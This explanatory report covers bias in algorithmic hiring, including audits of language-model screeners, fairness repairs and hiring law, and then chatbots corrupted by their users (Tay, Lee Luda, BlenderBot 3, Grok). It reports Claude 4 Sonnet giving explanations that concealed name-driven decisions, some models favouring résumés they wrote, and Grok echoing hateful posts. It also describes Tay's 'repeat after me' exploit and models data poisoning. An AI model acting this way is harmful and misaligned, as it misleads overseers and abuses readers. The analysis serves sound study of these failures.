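Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to correct the embedding itself. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and found the single direction that best summarised the ten differences. They called it the gender direction, $g$. For every word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part of its list $w$ that lay along $g$:

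$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The product $w\cdot g$ measures the size of the word's component along the gender direction, and the division rescales the list to length 1. In a toy embedding with two numbers per word, the first for gender, "receptionist" might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender part leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

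Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that neutral words could also be linked through gender. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". After the correction, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the softball end of the softball–football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was.

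Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the gender information remained in the corrected embedding. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted these words into two groups using only their similarity in the corrected embedding. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original leaning of 88.9 per cent of 4,000 others, down from 98.3 per cent before the correction.

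After the correction, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", as intended. But it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the procedure left most similarities between pairs of words unchanged. The gender direction had been the strongest proxy in the embedding, but many weaker ones, like the ten verbs, remained in the other numbers. Gonen and Goldberg chose the most strongly gendered words, so their percentages would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. But when Parasurama and Sedoc tried the corrected embedding on résumés, their measure of how well a classifier could identify the applicant's sex fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

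These experiments are now dated because they corrected a fixed list of numbers for each word. Current language models compute new numbers for a word each time it appears, using the text around it. Later removal methods work on those numbers too. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a classifier to predict sex, removes the direction that the classifier relies on, and repeats this until classifiers of that type can do little better than guess. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, achieves the same result in one calculation and changes the numbers as little as possible.

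The guarantee these methods offer covers only linear classifiers, which add up weighted numbers. Suppose the men's résumés have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and the women's (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. No weighted sum can separate the two groups, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A neural network can learn an equivalent rule. Removal also discards legitimate information correlated with sex. If women in an applicant pool are more likely than men to have nursing experience, a hospital's screening model may lose some of its ability to recognise nurses.

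### Three other repairs, and what they cost

Engineers can leave the words in and change how much each example counts. A standard scheme gives each group of examples a weight equal to the number expected if sex and hiring were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The invented firm hired 36 per cent of all applicants, so the expected numbers are 144 hired men and 36 hired women. It actually hired 160 men and 20 women, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.9 and each hired woman 1.8. Rejected men get 1.07 and rejected women 0.8. With these weights, the hiring rate is 36 per cent both for applicants who used the verb and for those who didn't. The verb no longer affects the score, although the engineers never identified it as a proxy.

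This is an impressive result for simple arithmetic, but it depends on the men and women being equally qualified. The hiring record can't confirm that they are, and if they aren't, the weights introduce an error of their own. The weights also make the model depend heavily on the 20 women the firm hired, so an accidental pattern in a few of their résumés can have a large effect. And they don't correct bias within each sex, so if the recruiters preferred women without children, the model will rank those women higher too.

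Another repair leaves the model alone and constrains its results by group. Parasurama and Sedoc cite LinkedIn's recruiter search, which adjusts its rankings to give the returned candidates a certain gender distribution. The invented firm could reserve 36 of its 180 places for women, matching their share of the applicants. This guarantees women those places, but within each group the model still ranks applicants who use the verb first. All 20 women who use it get a place, and the other 80 compete for the remaining 16. The men's 144 places all go to users of the verb, so the 160 men who don't use it get none. Li and colleagues found that a rigid quota can also select weak candidates.

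A constraint on errors does not fix the numbers in advance. It might require a model to recognise the same proportion of suitable men as of suitable women, which is the comparison De-Arteaga and colleagues made for each occupation. That works for biographies, because the first sentence gives the person's occupation. In the invented firm, the only record of who was suitable is the recruiters' decisions, so a model that picked exactly the 160 men and 20 women they hired would recognise 100 per cent of the recorded suitable candidates of each sex and meet the constraint.

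The remaining option is to use the applicant's sex openly. If the training data include it, the model can attribute the whole difference in hiring to sex and give the verb no weight, because the verb adds no further information. The engineers then enter the same value for sex for every applicant when they calculate scores. If that value is the average of the two sexes, weighted by their numbers, everyone in the invented firm scores 0.36. Without data on sex, the model could not separate the recruiters' preference for men from the effect of the verb. Hiding a characteristic can also backfire, as it did for Black and Hispanic applicants in Li and colleagues' exploration model.

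Like reweighting, this requires a record of each past applicant's sex, which many employers don't have. The job site in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, stopped recording it for new users in September 2021. The researchers had to infer it from first names, using data from about 600,000 users who had reported both their name and sex. Their method could not classify names missing from that data, and it could assign only "male" or "female". Such guesses may be accurate enough to measure an average gap, but they are a poor basis for correcting one person's score.

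A correction is hardest to defend legally when it depends on the applicant's sex. Adding 0.20 to every woman's score would cancel the recruiters' bias in the invented firm. But in the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of sex or race. A résumé score may well count as such a test. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in *Kalanke* (1995) against a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Reweighting, or entering one value for everybody, should be easier to defend, because two applicants with identical résumés get identical scores. Ignoring sex altogether also carries legal risk, because American law lets applicants challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes women unless the employer can show that it is related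 to the job.

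## Testing a hiring tool for bias, and what tests of language models find

An applicant who wants to challenge a hiring practice on this ground must first show that it excludes one group more than another. The usual measure is the *adverse impact ratio*. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, and the ratio compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

$$\text{adverse impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

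Guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so a ratio above or below 0.80 does not settle a court case.

For the recruiters in the invented firm, the ratio was 0.50 (20 per cent of the women against 40 per cent of the men). The model given only one verb did worse, selecting 14 per cent of the women and 42 per cent of the men, a ratio of 0.33. Its average scores for the two sexes were almost equal, so an auditor has to calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

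### What the ratio misses

The ratio does not account for applicants' qualifications. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, equal selection rates hide unfair treatment, and if they are less qualified, a fair process may fail the test. An employer can also raise its ratio by choosing weak candidates from the group with the lower selection rate.

With few applicants, one decision can change the result. A firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women has a ratio of 0.67, and hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women pass an early screen, the ratio is 0.92, close to parity, although the screen rejects women five times as often.

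Comparing only broad groups can hide a disparity that affects a narrower one. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a firm hires 40 White men, 50 White women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The firm hires 80 women and 90 men, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.89. The ratio for Black applicants compared with White applicants is also 0.89. But Black women have a selection rate of 0.30, against 0.50 for White women and Black men, which gives a ratio of 0.60.

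### Sending the same résumé under two names

In a name-swap test, researchers copy a résumé, change only the name, and see whether the decision changes, so they don't have to judge who is better qualified. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline and colleagues ran a much larger version, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies.

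Auditing software this way is much cheaper, because a computer can collect thousands of decisions in a day. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that turn a whole document into an embedding and rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job description's. Across nine occupations, the models favoured White-associated names in 85 per cent of the statistical tests and female-associated names in only 11 per cent.

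Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 text-generating language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview, considering one candidate at a time.

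This gave 24,024 pairs per model. A pair that gets the same answer twice adds nothing to the gap, so the result depends on the split pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=0.0212$$

White names therefore had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. To check whether this could be luck, the researchers used McNemar's test, which asks how far the split pairs are from an even division:

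$$\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}\approx 186$$

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

Swapping male and female names produced a similar gap in favour of men. The newer models did not repeat either result. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

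| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Some of the smaller gaps, including Gemini's on race and Gemma's on sex, are no longer significant once the researchers correct for the number of models they tested.

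An average gap can hide how often a name matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names. But it favoured one candidate over the other in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of them. The reported gap implies that it chose the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White candidate in 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average. Some of them may have nothing to do with race, since any two names differ in other ways. Swapping one White name for another would show how often that happens.

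A gap of this size is more likely to break the four-fifths rule when the employer is more selective. If a tool advances 53 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other, the ratio is 0.94. If it advances 13 and 10 per cent, the gap is still three points but the ratio is 0.77.

### What happens when the prompt looks like a real job

Earlier studies had reported that telling a model not to discriminate removed its bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that those tests were too simple. They took real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. When the prompts contained little other context, the warnings kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

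The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Text about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the time. In Mistral Small, whose weights anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

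Asking the three leading models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks thought the companies' language about diversity might be responsible, so they deleted it from the Meta text, but the gap stayed about the same size.

In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often, and changing the name on the résumé changed its decision in 63 cases. Its explanations for those decisions never mentioned race or sex. They contained only ordinary comments about qualifications, so a recruiter could not have detected the bias by reading them.

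Removing names did not solve the problem either. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership of an alumni technology network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured alumni of the Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, but a correction built only from racial differences reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

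### Why the direction differs between studies

Gao and colleagues think the training that companies apply after pretraining explains the change since 2023. They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White names from its pretraining text, that later training pushed models too far the other way, and that newer methods are bringing them back towards neutral. The racial gap in OpenAI's models fits this explanation, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 and then −0.14. But the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not vary the training. Two Llama models released within months of each other also had very different gaps, −3.01 for the small one and −0.16 for the large one.

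The type of model may also matter. The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested measure similarity between documents and do not answer questions, so the kind of training that teaches a chatbot to answer fairly might have little effect on them. That could explain why they still favoured White names in 2024, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Other results don't fit a simple change over time. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, cites a large experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which several models gave women's names higher scores but Black men's names lower ones. A test that averages over men and women could miss this combination. The same paper cites two studies on India. One found that names from dominant castes were shortlisted more often, and the other found that names signalling caste, sex or region had no significant effect. *Bias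 in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names across eight groups, including Hispanic and Asian men and women, a wider range than in most American audits.

The way an auditor asks the question can create a gap between groups. A model that compares two applicants may tend to pick whichever comes first. If the auditor always puts the White name first, this tendency will look like racial bias. Asking again with the order reversed exposes the mistake. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and preferences for one position were about as large as the demographic effects.

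The job and the quality of the résumé also affect the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless versions. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female. One Claude model scored a well-qualified human-resources candidate higher when the résumé had a name of either sex. An ordinary name-swap test would miss both effects because it doesn't include a nameless résumé.

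These studies don't support a general claim that language models favour one group. An employer would have to test the model it uses, with its own prompt, jobs and cut-off, and test again after changing any of them. Even the more realistic experiments by Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screener would have.

### Correcting the bias inside the model

Since instructions failed so easily, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the numbers a model computes as it reads. Their method, affine concept editing, resembles the removal of a gender direction from word embeddings, but it works on every layer of a language model. For race, they ran the model on texts about Black and White people, averaged its internal numbers for each group, and took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this difference gives a direction $u$. They then moved every list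 of internal numbers $v$ to a neutral point along that direction:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v-\big(v\cdot u-b\big)\,u$$

Here $v\cdot u$ is the list's position along the racial direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts about Black people average 3 and texts about White people average 1, $b$ is 2, and résumés at 2.8 and 1.3 both move to 2. The researchers did the same for sex. In early trials, setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged some models.

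The correction brought every measured gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had built the correction from an unrelated set of invented texts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, two models lost less than half a point and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

This result is better than one would expect from the experiments with word embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg showed that plenty of gender information remained after one direction was removed. Some may remain here too, but Karvonen and Marks measured whether decisions changed, which matters more to an applicant. Their repair requires access to a model's internal numbers. They applied it to four models with downloadable weights, but an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't use it. They also tested only two races and two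 sexes, so the method might not remove bias against older or disabled applicants.

### Models that prefer their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models can favour résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones by people or by other models, a bias that does not depend on the applicant's identity. The researchers compared 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building site with versions that models had generated. The originals all dated from before generative AI became common, so the researchers could be confident that people had written them.

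An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by guessing which model the employer uses. The adverse impact ratio would reveal this advantage only if some groups used that model more than others. A name-swap test would not reveal it, because both copies of the résumé have the same wording.

### Laws that require testing

New York City requires the selection-rate test by law. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, employers that use automated tools for hiring decisions must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary with the ratios, and tell candidates about the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

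If a tool gives scores, the city's rules require a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers and 48 of them are men, the selection rates are 12 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women, and the ratio is 0.17.

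In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement as ineffective. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases.

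The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its duties for hiring tools are not yet in force. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so their makers must assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Developers must also use representative training data and examine it for possible bias, which bears closely on the problem behind biased hiring models. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the first group of high-risk duties, which includes those for hiring, to 2 December 2027.

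American states have mostly extended existing discrimination law. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and it bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects, but applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

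### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American lawsuit on automated hiring concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé includes a degree from Morehouse, one of the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. He says employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

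FairNow, a vendor of AI compliance software, says that Mobley's suit cited Amazon's tool as an example of biased screening. The citation does not show that the example persuaded a court or led to a law.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers, even though it only supplies them with software. At this stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that the ruling relied on Mobley's allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than applying an employer's criteria "in a rote way". Lin allowed the claims about unequal effects to proceed, but found that Mobley had not adequately alleged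 that Workday intended to discriminate.

Later rulings have widened the case. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot sue over unequal effects on different age groups. In June 2026 she let people who live outside California go ahead with claims under the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* notes that Workday would be liable for its own conduct under this law, whether or not its customers were liable.

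No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the data needed to test it is hard to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold its own bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises November 2026 filings in which Workday said that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data did not include it. Without the applicants' ages, nobody can calculate an adverse impact ratio for older people.

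More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent much larger classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday has asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the existing group. It says that employers make the decisions, that each customer configures the tools differently, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, rejection by an employer that uses Workday is weak evidence that an algorithm was responsible. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

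## Chatbots that learn from their users: Microsoft's Tay

People who talk to a chatbot that learns from conversation often know that it is learning, and some may try to teach it to be abusive, whereas recruiters rarely make decisions with a future hiring model in mind.

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The company wanted to entertain people and study how they talk to software. Tay could tell jokes, play games and comment on photographs. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that its training drew partly on the repartee of improvisational comedians. In a post on 25 March, Microsoft wrote that it had planned "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the kind that occurred.

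Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or roughly 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they went out. Some praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or called for genocide. One insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom online harassers had been targeting for years. Microsoft took Tay offline shortly after midnight and spent hours deleting the worst tweets.

On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis and then got stuck, telling people several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. These messages reached more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay offline for good.

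### Repeating abuse and learning it

Users could have made Tay post abuse in two ways, which many retellings treat as one. In the first, a user could type "repeat after me" followed by some text, and Tay would post the text. This requires only a simple copying rule and would not affect Tay's later conversations. In the second, which is the only one that would be data poisoning, Tay could have learned from abusive conversations and later given abusive replies to people who had not asked for them.

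PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset towards racist language, which Tay then used unprompted with innocent users. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* gives the same explanation, but the exchange it describes in most detail shows only copying. A user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay declined to comment on such issues, but the user then got the remark by using "repeat after me".

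The evidence that Tay copied its users is strong. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) drew on a search of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A discussion of Tay began at 11:00 on 4chan, a message board known for organised pranks. For hours its users tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, with little success. At about 16:50 someone on Twitter stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions appeared on 4chan.

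Thomas at first wrote that Tay had absorbed the copied text and reused it in other conversations. He withdrew this the same day, after searching for examples and finding none. He also believed that the command was a hand-written rule left over from older software. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), he points to ALICE, a free chatbot whose published rules cover similar phrases. But the match is poor, because ALICE copies text in response to "repeat this" and responds to "repeat after me" by telling the user to stop playing word games. Microsoft has not confirmed where the command came from.

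There is less evidence that Tay learned abuse from its users, though it certainly produced some offensive replies that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that when the magazine's reporter made a mild joke about Tay's taste in music, Tay replied with a crude remark about sexual violence.

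But an unprompted reply could have come from the public data that Microsoft used before the launch. Thomas thought the Gervais reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that joins related topics without understanding them. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism, so it does not seem to have been steadily taught one view.

Microsoft's staff may have caused some of the changes in Tay's replies during the day. Tay first sent a user a reply that seemed to support Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn. Later it sent several people nearly identical messages condemning the campaign. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took this as a sign that the team had intervened.

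Microsoft's own statements give some support to both explanations, that Tay learned its inappropriate responses and that it copied them. One statement, which The Verge printed, attributed the responses to Tay's learning and to the conversations some people were having with it. Another, in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016), blamed users who had worked together "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which fits copying better.

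Tay could plausibly have learned quickly by reusing what users said to it. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay could store conversations, search them and rank possible answers, as Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce did. If Tay stored new conversations as they happened, an insult from one user could have become a reply to another within minutes, without any change to a model's weights.

Comparing Tay's replies before and after 16:50 could show whether it learned from its users. If it did, phrases from the attack would appear more often after that time in replies to people who had not used them. Microsoft had the records to check this but published no technical account. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, but they studied what people thought of it, not how it worked. Copying explains many of the worst tweets, but Tay may also have learned some abuse from users.

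### How a few users can dominate online learning

Whatever happened to Tay, a small group can take over a system that learns from everybody's messages. The group's influence depends on its share of the messages, which may be much larger than its share of the users.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in an hour. Of these, 980 send five ordinary messages each, 4,900 in all. The other 20 are hostile and send 105 abusive messages each, 2,100 in all. The hostile users are 2 per cent of the users but send 30 per cent of the 7,000 messages.

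If the chatbot imitates the messages it receives and updates itself every hour, its behaviour might follow this rule:

$$p_{t+1}=0.9\,p_t+0.1\,s_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the proportion of the bot's replies that are abusive after $t$ updates, and $s_t$ is the proportion of new messages that are abusive. Each update keeps nine-tenths of the old behaviour and takes one-tenth from the new messages. If 30 per cent of new messages are always abusive, a bot that starts with no abusive replies will give 3 per cent after one update and about 20 per cent after ten, and the proportion will gradually approach 30 per cent.

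Success can also attract more attackers. BuzzFeed News reports that others joined in once it became clear that people could make Tay post almost anything. Suppose the abusive share of the messages rises with the abusive share of the replies:

$$s_t=0.30+0.5\,p_t$$

The bot now moves towards 60 per cent abusive replies, because at that level the new messages are also 60 per cent abusive (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60). In this feedback loop of online learning, the bot's output changes who talks to it and what they write, and their messages then change its output.

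The hostile group has even more influence on a subject that few other people discuss. If all 2,100 of its messages are about one small religious group and only 20 of the ordinary messages are, the hostile users supply 99 per cent of the messages the bot learns from on that subject. The bot's replies about football and the weather could remain pleasant, so a test of its average behaviour might miss the problem.

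An engineer could limit how many messages from each account count, but attackers can open more accounts. The table shows the hostile group's share of the messages in each case.

| Arrangement | All messages | Messages on the targeted subject |
|---|---|---|
| Every message counts | 30% | 99% |
| At most five count per account | 2% | 83% |
| Same limit, but each attacker opens 21 accounts | 30% | 99% |

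A real system might update more slowly or weight messages differently, but a single user can be enough to corrupt a small bot. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He traced the change in the logs to one vitriolic person. Months later, after many other conversations, the bot had improved but still made occasional racist remarks. The account comes from an unverified comment on a web forum, but the slow recovery fits the calculation, in which each update removes only a fraction of what the bot has learned.

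### Why XiaoIce had less trouble

Microsoft had some reason to expect Tay to succeed. Its chatbot XiaoIce had been talking to people in China since 2014, and the company said it had about 40 million users. Neff and Nagy, citing another account of the project, put the number at 20 million registered users. Even by the lower figure, XiaoIce had been tested with far more people than most chatbots.

The best-known explanation for the difference is censorship. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes Ars Technica journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that China's controls on speech had protected XiaoIce. Censors delete forbidden messages, and users restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts. Bright offered this only as an intuition. It also doesn't explain what happened in Japan, which has no comparable censorship. BuzzFeed News reports that Microsoft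 had released a similar bot there without anything like Tay's trouble.

Neff and Nagy point out that XiaoIce ran on social networks less public than Twitter. That would matter to a prankster, because nobody else sees an offensive reply in a private chat unless someone shares it. Tay's replies appeared in public under Microsoft's name. The explanation fits the events on 4chan, where people shared screenshots of their successes. But the bots also differed in language, age and users, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered most.

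In August 2017 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company Tencent had removed XiaoIce and another chatbot from the messaging service QQ after they gave unpatriotic replies. XiaoIce had told users that its "China dream" was to go to America. Few people outside China would call that reply offensive, so XiaoIce's better reputation abroad depended partly on what people there found offensive.

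### Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3

A chatbot can become abusive without an attack if its makers train it on unsuitable conversations. In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. About 750,000 people used it in three weeks. The chatbot made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people to some of them, and Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

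Luda's training data came from private chats that people had uploaded to another Scatter Lab app, which analysed how affectionate their partners were. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people to develop Luda without proper consent, and fined it 103.3 million won. Luda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Some replies reportedly contained real people's names and addresses.

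Luda's users also tried to provoke it, and many sent it sexual messages, but they had not written the sentences it chose from. Those sentences showed how people really talk to a partner, so Luda sounded natural, but they were poor examples of how a company's product should talk to strangers. Luda could send anyone a remark that two people had understood as a private joke, because the record contained little about their relationship.

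Meta, the owner of Facebook, took more precautions with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to the American public in August 2022. The bot did not change its weights during conversations. Meta stored conversations and ratings of the bot's replies from users who consented, and planned to train later versions on them. Reporters still got the bot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories within days. Meta said that users had flagged about 290 of 260,000 replies (0.11 per cent) as inappropriate. Only a quarter of participants gave feedback, so the true number may have been higher.

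In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Da Ju and colleagues at Meta also studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful and hostile users. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a model learns to separate safe messages from toxic ones using labels from both kinds of user. A hostile user might, for example, label abuse as safe. The researchers compared methods that judge each label separately with methods that judge each user by all their submissions. Judging users worked best in most settings, and tests on conversations from a deployed chatbot gave similar results.

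If someone labels one insult as safe, it could be a mistake or an honest disagreement. If the same person disagrees with other users on 15 labels out of 20, a mistake is much less likely, and an engineer can discount all 20. Judging accounts by their record works less well when attackers keep opening new ones, since each has too short a record to judge. It also risks discounting honest people in a minority, such as a dialect speaker who correctly labels a phrase as harmless when most other users disagree.

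### Grok in July 2025

A chatbot with fixed weights can still echo its users, because their words are part of its input. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed Grok's *system prompt*, the instructions a developer adds to a model's input in every conversation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's statement.

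According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored some old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. They included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, along with directions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The company wrote that these lines made Grok prioritize agreeing with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over refusing or answering responsibly.

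Grok's weights ($w$ in the training formula) stayed the same, while its input ($x$) changed. This could affect readers in much the same way as if Grok had learned from the hateful posts. But xAI could reverse the change by deleting a few lines of the input, whereas a model that has learned abuse needs new training or an earlier copy of its weights.

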